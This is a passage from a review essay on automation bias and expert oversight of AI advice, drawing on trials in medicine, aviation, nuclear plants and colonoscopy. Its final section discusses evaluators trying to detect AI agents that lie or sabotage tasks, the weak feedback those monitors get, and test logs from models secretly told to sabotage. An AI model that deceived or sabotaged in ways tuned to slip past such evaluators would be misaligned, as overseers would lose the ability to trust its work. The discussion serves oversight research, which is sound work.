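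The study can't measure that trade-off, because every physician saw the citations. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second attempt. The passages were extracts from medical texts, and the AI did not explain how they supported its answer. A rationale with that explanation might be more persuasive, or it might make a gap in the evidence easier to see.

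### Deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied over-reliance by inserting errors into the AI's advice. They ran the study in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional resources. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT.

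One group received recommendations without errors. For the other group, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. If all the loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases would have fallen by about 28 points.

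Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias. Akhtar (2025) had also written in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, that a larger gap between the groups would indicate a stronger bias. But the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Suppose physicians would have scored 74% without AI. Then good advice raised their scores by 11 points and bad advice barely lowered them. If they would have scored 85%, good advice didn't help and bad advice lowered their scores by nearly 12 points. The trial had no unaided group, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

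The mammography figures from Dratsch and colleagues need similar caution, since they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones. Both studies show that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice. Neither measures the effect of a rationale, because the researchers varied whether the advice was correct, not whether it came with reasons. The Pakistani trial also can't show how much the AI training helped, because all the physicians had received it.

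### How closely the trials match the question

The table compares the five trials on the features that matter most for detecting rare failures.

| Study | Verdict-only condition | Reviewers | AI errors | What reviewers judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Partly: the short answer often included reasons | Practising radiologists | 20–25% with the rationale or short answer | Images with a written description |
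| Xu and colleagues | Yes, with the AI's confidence | The public, medical students and primary care physicians | About 17% for the public, 21% for physicians | Images only |
| Khanna and colleagues | Yes | Medical students | 27% | Written cases |
| Chanda and colleagues | No | Physicians working in dermatology | About 13% | Written questions |
| Qazi and colleagues | No | Physicians | 50% in the flawed-advice group | Written cases |

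None of the trials tested rare errors. The lowest error rate was about one in eight, or about two wrong answers in 16 questions. People would probably catch a smaller share of rarer errors because of the prevalence effect, and these trials can't show whether rationales would reduce or worsen that problem. Reviewers might stop reading the rationales if a system is nearly always right, in which case the rationales would persuade them less but also help them less in checking answers.

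The trials also gave experts little chance to use the kind of recognition that a rationale might displace. In three of them, reviewers had only written material, and someone else had already chosen which findings to mention. The radiologists in the Spitzer trial had images, but they also had descriptions that sometimes stated what the scans showed. Only Xu and colleagues gave people images alone, and their physicians could rarely identify the disease without help.

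A modified version of the Spitzer trial would come closer to answering the question. Radiologists would judge scans without a description of the findings, and the AI would give the same diagnoses whether or not it included a rationale. Each radiologist would see a long run of correct advice before an error appeared. To keep errors rare, each radiologist would see only one or two, so the researchers would need many radiologists and a varied set of errors to collect enough cases.

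## Experiments on when the AI speaks and what it asks of the reviewer

If an AI's answer or reasons can draw reviewers away from their own judgement, an organisation could delay showing this output or make reviewers do some work before accepting it. In experiments, some of these remedies reduced over-reliance. However, people may just be following the AI less in general, which lowers accuracy when the AI is right. None of the experiments tested errors as rare as those of a highly reliable system.

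### Pilots and the computer's route

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and timing. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as each case began.

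In one of the four cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged. A western route made more sense.

| What the pilots could use | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Drawing and routes on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
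| Both, with a suggestion at the start | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The difference between one pilot and four could easily be chance. The pilots' reasoning is more informative. Those who got the early suggestion did look at alternatives, and several worked out a western route but rejected it only because the forecast included moderate turbulence late in the flight. They then went back to the computer's route without asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

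An easier case produced a clearer difference. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer accepted its path close to the north of a storm. Of the ten who drew their own routes, two chose that path and six stayed further away. Drawing a route meant choosing each leg, so these pilots zoomed in on the point where they could turn, saw how near the storm would be, and considered that it might move. Both paths were acceptable, so nobody made a serious mistake. But the case shows how a ready-made answer can remove the step at which a skilled person would have noticed a risk, even when, as here, the computer gives no written reasons.

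Working without suggestions also had drawbacks. In another case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the ten never checked the winds. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes keeping a person "in the loop" as the usual "safety valve" for systems that fail in situations their designers didn't foresee. That person can fail too, as when one pilot chose the poor eastern route to San Antonio without any suggestion from the computer.

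### Recording a judgement first

In human-first review, the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's yes-or-no flags and confidence scores from the start. The other eight gave provisional answers, then saw the AI's output and could revise them.

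| | AI shown from the start | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged by the AI that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the researchers took the majority view of other radiologists as the correct answer. The margins of error are too wide to be sure that human-first review helped when the AI was wrong. It seems to have made radiologists rely less on the AI in general, with accuracy slightly higher when the AI was wrong and slightly lower otherwise.

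A small loss on correct advice matters a lot when errors are rare. If the percentages in the table are exactly right and an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, human-first review would prevent about one extra mistake on those 20 cases and add about 20 on the other 980. It would be worthwhile only if an accepted AI error did about 25 times as much harm as a needless objection, which may be true in some medical work.

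The anchoring was also weaker for findings that needed immediate treatment, where it could do the most harm. Radiologists reported 67% of the AI's flags for these findings when they saw the flags from the start and 65% when they made their own judgment first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the critical findings.

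The radiologists in the human-first group revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's, and they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer first protects mistaken judgements as well as correct ones, but a rationale can still overcome it. The Wuhan medical students in Khanna's experiment all recorded an answer first, and a rationale still persuaded many of them to abandon correct ones. Xu's physicians seemed to defer more when the rationale came first, but that difference could have been due to chance.

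Experts don't always defer to an AI when they see its answer first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined how second readers of mammograms responded to a first reading by either an AI or a person. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if that reading came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had set.

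### The AI as first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied an AI that gave reasons, whereas the radiologists saw only flags and scores. They randomly assigned 70 American physicians to use a specially instructed version of GPT-4 as either a first or a second opinion on up to six written cases. The system listed diagnoses and next steps, and could then compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both.

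Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first opinion. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that affect patients most directly, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher than the second-opinion group (1.1 to 16). In this experiment, having doctors review the case before the AI therefore lowered their scores on those decisions, and it saved no time.

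The AI scored 87% on its own, so any arrangement that brought doctors closer to its answers would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues did not separate out the cases the AI got wrong, so the trial can't show which order led doctors to correctly override it more often. The closest evidence is from the second-opinion group, which was scored both before and after seeing the AI's analysis. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

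The trial also revealed a problem with the human-first procedure, in which doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases and 3% of first-opinion cases. The AI had instructions to disregard the doctor's answers, but those answers apparently still influenced its output. A doctor's mistake could therefore be repeated in a second opinion that seemed independent. Human-first review needs a system that produces its answer before it receives the reviewer's.

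### Suggestions before the first hypothesis

Family doctors form their first ideas about a patient within seconds, and those ideas determine which questions they ask. Advice that arrives after the questions may be too late. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* with 297 British family doctors, who each diagnosed nine simulated patients by asking for information.

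One group worked unaided. A second group read a short introduction to the patient, then saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking any questions. A third group asked questions and gave a preliminary diagnosis, then saw a list of the diagnoses that their questions had not ruled out. Accuracy was 63% without help, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. Only the early list was reliably better than no help, but the difference between the early and late lists may have been due to chance.

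In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (2017), Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues then built the early list into a medical records system and tested it with 34 family doctors, who saw actors playing patients. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 49.5% without the list to 58.3% with it. Consultations lasted 14.4 minutes on average with the list and 13.7 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

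These results count against a rule that people should always answer before the AI does, but they don't show that an early rationale is safe. In the 2014 study, the list was in random order and included no argument for any diagnosis, so it gave doctors more to consider without favouring one answer. It also always contained the correct diagnosis, unlike some of the five-item lists in the Spitzer trial.

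The kind of work also matters. A family doctor who never thinks of ovarian cancer may never ask the question that would reveal it. A radiologist already has the whole image and can re-examine any part of it after a late suggestion. Early suggestions should therefore help most when reviewers have to decide what information to collect, and human-first review should do least harm when all the evidence is already available. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of work.

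### Pathologists who changed correct answers

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied how strongly an AI's estimate influences an expert's. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the AI's estimate on the screen, along with example images and markings of the cells the AI had detected. In both sessions, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

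The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count harmful changes, the researchers checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (7%), an expert who had been right alone became wrong when the AI was wrong. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone became right when the AI was right.

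Across all the images, the final estimates fitted this formula, apart from a constant:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate.

For example, if we ignore the constant, an expert who had said 30% and then saw the AI's 10% would settle on about 21%. If the true figure was 30%, this compromise would put the sample on the wrong side of the line. The expert can make this mistake without believing the AI, just by moving partway towards its figure.

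| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight on own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but the resulting errors were larger and the AI's estimate had more influence. With only 19 reversals in each condition, the difference in error size is uncertain. The AI's greater influence is better established, because it also appeared in a separate test across all the images.

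The 7% figure is hard to interpret. The 560 judgements include many in which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, so the rate among correct judgements that faced wrong advice must be higher. But people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes cross the 25% line without any help. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with it. Random variation is less likely to explain all of the shift towards the AI's estimates, since Rosbach and colleagues found that experts moved towards them even when this made their own estimates worse.

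More experienced participants relied on the AI less, but they may also have ignored more of its good estimates, so they weren't necessarily better at rejecting its errors.

### Prompts that demand effort

Cognitive forcing functions are procedures that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. They come from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples from those fields. An AI system might show its advice only on request, make the user wait for it, or require the user to answer first, as in human-first review.

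*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that such measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. But it found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, benefited most. A workplace can't choose its reviewers on that basis alone, and reviewers who dislike the extra steps may look for ways around them.

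Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They did worst among people with a low need for cognition. The paper also describes five studies, totalling 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. This fits the heatmap experiments, in which only the factory workers had a quick way to check the AI.

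A prompt can therefore make people work harder without helping them see what is wrong. The wording may matter especially for experts. A radiologist who feels uneasy about a scan may have no reason to give when asked "Why might the AI be wrong?", and the unease could then seem unfounded. The radiologist can answer "What is your own answer?" without giving a reason. Laboratory work on giving reasons suggests that the two prompts could have different effects, but the forcing experiments described here did not compare them on tasks that depend on tacit expertise.

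### Evidence for and against

Other researchers would change what the AI provides. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which need not recommend anything. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The person chooses a hypothesis, and the system supplies evidence for and against it, or evidence that favours it over a rival. With such a system, a radiologist assessing the chest-wall tumour in the Seoul study could have asked for the evidence against sarcoma, which the persuasive rationale could leave out.

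The proposal draws on Klein's work on frames. A rationale gives the reviewer one frame and the facts that support it, whereas evaluative AI is meant to help reviewers test their own frames.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version based on "weight of evidence". In its standard form, this is

weight of evidence = log [P(finding | hypothesis true) / P(finding | hypothesis false)].

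A finding that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true has a weight of about +1.1, and one that is half as likely has a weight of about −0.7. The person can see which findings support the hypothesis, which count against it, and how strongly. In experiments, people using this system made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They were also slightly more likely than the recommendation group to reject help they should have accepted. Because overall accuracy rose, the improvement can't have come only from ignoring the AI more often.

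However, a later test, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found no significant improvement in decisions. Participants made little use of the evidence, and their thinking resembled that of people using ordinary AI advice. Evaluative AI relies on users being curious about more than one answer, so, like cognitive forcing, it may work less well for people who don't enjoy the effort.

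It is also limited in handling anomalies because the system can assign weights only to features it has measured and hypotheses it can represent. Something strange in a scan that the system doesn't register will appear in neither column of evidence, so reviewers would still have to notice it themselves. The balanced display could nonetheless look more complete than a one-sided argument.

### How rare the errors were

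None of the reviewers in these experiments had time to get used to an AI that was almost always right. The AI in Fogliato's experiment had the lowest reported error rate, at about 6% of findings, but each X-ray had 33 findings to check, so the radiologists faced about two errors per image on average. The pilots received one poor suggestion in four cases. About half the pathologists' images had substantial errors in the AI's cell detection.

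Long experience with a reliable system could weaken each remedy. Reviewers who have agreed with the AI for months may start to record hasty first guesses because they know its answer will follow, much as people searched mammograms less thoroughly when they expected computer marks later. Prompts to say why the AI might be wrong could also become routine. If the AI errs in 20 of 1,000 cases, reviewers who must respond to the prompt every time will write 980 objections to correct answers.

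Human-first review does make this kind of decline measurable, because it records reviewers' judgements before they see the AI's answer. Researchers could track the accuracy of those first judgements over months of ordinary work. If that accuracy fell, the reviewers would be getting less careful or losing skill. If it held steady while correct overrides declined, they would still be noticing problems but deferring to the AI.

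## Workplace evidence on procedures, automated advice and lasting skill

Explicit guidance could suppress experts' judgement while they are using it, or it could erode their skill over months as they practise less on their own. Suppression should end when the guidance is removed. Lost skill would also affect the cases an expert handles without help, and it would take time to recover.

Evidence on these two harms comes from nuclear plants, breast screening and colonoscopy, though none of it involves written AI rationales. Nuclear crews noticed much that their procedures didn't cover, but sometimes waited for written permission to act on it. AI support in breast screening did not lead to more missed cancers. Results from colonoscopy studies are mixed on whether doctors get worse at working without AI.

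### Nuclear crews and procedures that didn't fit

In an emergency, nuclear plant operators follow written procedures that specify which instruments to check, how to interpret them and what to do next. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied emergencies that these procedures did not fully cover. They ran four scenarios on training simulators at two plants and analysed 38 performances, mostly by crews of four or five.

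In the first two scenarios, reactor coolant leaked into a low-pressure cooling system outside containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The first symptoms looked like an ordinary leak inside containment, and the procedures led crews to the instructions for that kind of leak.

In the first scenario, crews reached a step that required them to find and isolate the leak but gave no advice on how to do it. Five of the 11 crews had noticed an early pressure alarm from the low-pressure system. All five checked that system's instruments and saw abnormal readings. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, five also missed the readings. Eight of the 11 crews eventually found a single explanation for all the symptoms.

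One of those eight crews had missed the alarm but kept returning to an odd early warning from a tank inside containment, which the supervising operator said was "weighing heavy on my mind". The crew suspected the pump seals, shut off that path and saw that the leak continued. They then went through a printout of past alarms and found the one they had missed.

In the second scenario, the researchers suppressed that alarm. Five of the nine crews still realised early on that this was not an ordinary leak, because the reactor was losing pressure quickly but pressure and humidity inside containment were not rising as they should have been. A more suitable procedure existed, but the written instructions gave eight crews no way to reach it, in most cases because the step that led there checked for a symptom that hadn't yet appeared. All nine crews eventually noticed the problem in the low-pressure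 system.

So experienced people can notice an anomaly, even something missing, while following instructions written for a different problem. But every crew had procedures, so the study can't show whether the crews would have noticed sooner without them.

### Noticing trouble without acting on it

In the third scenario, the reactor lost its normal means of removing heat, and a relief valve was leaking although the instruments showed it as closed. The procedures covered the loss of heat removal but gave no help with the leak. Five of the eight crews identified it.

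A written caution allowed crews to start the emergency injection of coolant at their own discretion if "conditions degrade", but six of the eight crews said afterwards that they had believed they must wait for a more specific criterion. The supervising operator of a crew that never found the leak told colleagues, "There's something we can't account for over here," then kept trying to restore heat removal. This may not have been a mistake, because injection could have delayed the restoration. But of the six crews that discussed injection during the emergency, four rejected it because they could find no instruction to do it. These crews had noticed that conditions were getting worse, so their problem was a high threshold for acting.

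Crews were more willing to depart from a step that plainly made no sense. In the fourth scenario, they restored the water supply and then returned to a procedure with a step that would have closed the valves they had just opened. All eight crews that reached this step left the valves open. A second step called for emergency injection because pressure was low. All seven crews that reached it skipped it because they thought their own cooling of the plant had lowered the pressure. Five were right, but the other two had a leak and should have injected coolant. One of those two corrected the mistake only later, when the crew met a different written criterion. Meehl warned that people can be too ready to depart from a rule in this way.

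Knowing the purpose of a step helped crews decide when to depart from it. In the first two scenarios, one step had crews check whether pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing", in order to detect a broken one. In 12 of the performances, pressure was falling because the crew was cooling the plant, and a literal answer would have sent the crew back to the start of the procedure. Nine of the 12 crews treated the pressure as stable and continued.

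This supports giving experts reasons, because people who know what an instruction is for can tell when it doesn't apply. However, the crews had learned the purpose in training, not during the emergency. They had also learned the purpose of a general rule, whereas an AI rationale gives reasons for a conclusion about the case at hand.

### Why plants keep the procedures

In every scenario, at least one crew failed to identify the problem. Procedures protect against such failures because they are based on symptoms and don't require a correct diagnosis. According to Roth and colleagues, crews that followed the procedures by rote would eventually have prevented severe reactor core damage, although conditions would have become much worse first. Engineers could add steps for these four scenarios but are unlikely to foresee every combination of faults and timing.

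Working through procedures also takes time that crews could spend on diagnosis. In the two scenarios with a leak into the low-pressure system, some crews split up, with one group following the procedure while the other looked for the leak. They reached the instructions for cooling down the plant after 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for crews that alternated between the two tasks. Crews that split up were faster at both plants, but crews chose how to organise themselves, so the more capable ones may have been more likely to split up.

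The study is relevant to suppression because it shows what experts do while they have guidance in front of them. It can't show whether years of following procedures had changed the crews' skill.

### Breast screening with AI scores and marks

The Swedish MASAI trial is the largest test described here of how well experts find rare targets with AI support. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In earlier results, reported in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), screening with AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work.

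Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore looked at interval cancers, those not detected at screening but found before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) reported a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

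With about 53,000 women in each group, those rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 cancers. The difference of 11, which ecancer describes as a 12% reduction, could easily be due to chance. The trial provides stronger evidence that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

The other results also favour AI support. Standard screening detected 73.8% of cancers, significantly fewer than AI-supported screening, according to epocrates. The rates of detected and interval cancers imply that AI-supported screening detected about 80%. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (the specificity), so the extra detections did not come from a greater readiness to raise alarms.

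These results are strong evidence against any general claim that AI support makes experts less perceptive. Cancer was rare, the radiologists were doing their normal work, and the outcome included cancers that both they and the AI had missed. The prevalence effect may still have played a role, and computer marks may still have drawn attention away from unmarked areas, but these effects did not outweigh the benefits.

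The AI could have caused radiologists in the trial to miss more of the cancers it scored as low risk, while helping them find enough other cancers to more than make up for those misses. To test this, researchers would need to score the standard group's mammograms afterwards and compare how often radiologists in the two groups found cancers that the AI rated as low risk. The AI also gave radiologists scores and marks without written rationales, so the trial did not test what a rationale would add.

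MASAI is therefore evidence only about suppression, and only when AI provides scores and marks. It does not measure loss of skill, because it did not test how well radiologists read without AI before and after months of using it. It also randomised women, not radiologists. If the same radiologists read for both groups, any loss of skill would have worsened the results of standard screening too, making AI look better by comparison.

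### Colonoscopy without AI after months with it

Evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the video during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after this change.

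The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after it (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Fortune (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly the cause.

Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that after the change, the centres randomly chose which examinations would use AI. Doctors therefore could not have kept the patients with obvious growths for the AI. But this random choice did not include patients from the earlier months. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that changes over time, seasonal differences or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall. For example, patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas.

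HMP Global Learning Network reports that patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so a modest shift towards younger patients would lower the detection rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, so a change in patient age is less likely to explain it. A comparison with doctors at similar centres that had no AI during the same months would have helped to rule out other explanations.

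Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using AI for some patients, and they may have searched less carefully when examining the others without it because they had got used to its help. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such software. A narrower search could become a habit that carries over to examinations without AI. Doctors might correct that habit within weeks of giving up AI, whereas lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

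### The follow-up in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied what happened after doctors stopped using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) 5 mm or larger.

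| Study and doctors | Before AI | While AI was in use | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% (examinations without AI) | – |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% (with AI) | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% (with AI) | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before using it. Six doctors found fewer polyps, five found more and two stayed about the same. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times those before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69, so the Norwegian data make a lasting loss of that size unlikely, but a loss of a few percentage points is possible.

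This is not a direct replication, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Such fading would fit a change in habits better than a loss of skill.

There are other ways to reconcile the two studies. AI didn't improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate even while they were using it. If they mostly ignored it, they had little reason to become dependent on it. The Norwegian measure also left out growths smaller than 5 mm, which a less careful search might be especially likely to miss. The less experienced doctors' results after the AI was removed are uncertain, since three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations then.

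A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI and found that their detection rates without it did not decline. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. Together, the later studies make a large, lasting loss of skill look less likely, but they don't rule out the effect reported in Poland.

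### What reasons might do to skill

The colonoscopy software marks places on a video without giving reasons. A written rationale could be worse for a reviewer's skill, because reading a finished argument gives less practice at working out the case. It could also be better, by teaching the reviewer what to look for.

Marks alone do not seem to have taught the less experienced Norwegian doctors much. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI. Some of the gain appeared to remain afterwards, but mainly because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few of the later examinations. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, almost none of the gain remained. Correct reasons might produce more lasting learning than marks, but these studies did not test that.

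To test the effect on skill, researchers could assign reviewers to work for several months without AI, with its verdicts only, or with verdicts and rationales. All three groups would regularly judge some cases without help, both during those months and after the AI was removed. If the rationale group did worse than the verdict-only group on unaided cases but quickly recovered after removal, the rationales had probably changed its habits. If it continued to do worse, they had probably reduced its skill. If it did worse only while rationales were on the screen, they would be suppressing the use of a skill the reviewers still had.

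## What the evidence implies for people who oversee AI

Human oversight of AI involves two different jobs. A radiologist who reviews an AI's suggested diagnoses is assessing patients, while someone who reads an AI agent's logs to find out whether it lied or sabotaged a task is assessing the AI itself. The evidence gives some support for trusting an expert's unexplained doubts in the first job, but much less in the second.

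### Two kinds of overseer

Doctors, engineers and analysts who check an AI's outputs can often meet the two conditions for trustworthy intuition, stable patterns and feedback, at least in part. A tumour looks the same whichever AI model reads the scan, so the skill a radiologist learned before the AI arrived still applies, and biopsies still provide some feedback. Knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong is a separate skill and harder to learn, because feedback is one-sided and an update can change which cases the AI gets wrong. A radiologist's feeling that a scan looks odd therefore deserves more weight than a feeling that the AI handles such scans badly.

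People who judge an AI system's behaviour are worse placed to get feedback and to rely on stable cues. Serious misbehaviour is rare, and an evaluator who wrongly decides that a model is honest may never find out. Developers also replace models every few months, so a phrase that accompanied evasive answers in one model may mean nothing in the next. Even an evaluator's feeling of reassurance is weak evidence that a model is honest. Someone who has read thousands of logs without finding a problem has learned what logs look like when nobody finds a problem, and some of those logs may contain misbehaviour that was missed.

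People can still notice things an AI misses. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked 416 online workers 3,957 questions, many about AI behaviour, such as whether a model had been deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three unaided workers was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the AI model Sonnet. The workers were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and this share was relatively large for questions about deception. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a share of only 8.9% on an earlier set of tasks. These shares are the most the workers' answers could add to the AI's accuracy, even if someone always knew when to prefer them.

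### Could long access build the skill?

Outside evaluators have often had little time with each model. OpenAI says it has given them early versions to test before release, starting with GPT-4. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had deeper access in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The assessment lasted four weeks, which is little time to learn what is normal for models from four companies.

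Longer access, like that given to some outside evaluators in late 2026, would allow more practice. If experts notice trouble by learning what is normal, an evaluator who worked with one model for months might recognise a kind of misbehaviour nobody had seen before. Working alongside the developer's staff could also help evaluators find out whether their suspicions were right.

But evaluators can't learn from access alone which of their judgements were correct. They also need cases with known answers, such as logs from a model that researchers have secretly instructed to sabotage a task. Evaluators could judge a mix of these and innocent logs when their access begins and again six months later, with some of the later logs coming from a newer model. If they improved only on the old model, they would have learned that model's habits. If they also improved on the new one, and more than a comparison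 group without access, they would have gained a skill that could remain useful as models change. None of the studies described here included such a test, so the claim that long access builds reliable intuition is plausible but unproven.

### Finding errors in long reasoning

An AI system's chain of thought can contain a hundred steps or more. For *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who each tried to find and explain the errors in one example. Several found the text too long or repetitive, and some couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises because the model kept revising earlier steps. The participants also disagreed about where to look. One checked the overall plan first, while another looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling.

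The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that divides a chain of thought into steps and maps which steps depend on which. It checks factual claims against web pages and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows. One participant used it on a question about the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977. The chain of thought included a statistic from memory, marked as uncertain, but later steps treated it as established. A summary of the reasoning could easily have left out the original doubt, which is a good reason to let investigators see the raw text.

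On 13 chains of thought, the tool found 80% of the faulty steps, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were faulty. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. Sixteen people tried the tool and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. Chen and colleagues had no comparison group that worked from plain text, so the ratings don't show that people found more errors with the tool. One participant said that working out the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

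### Experts who noticed errors but kept their ratings

Experts in another study seemed to recognise bad AI judgements without acting on them. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing. The experts first rated the videos alone, then saw an AI judge's scores and rationales, said how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale.

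| | Altered AI scores | Correct AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 312 | 960 |
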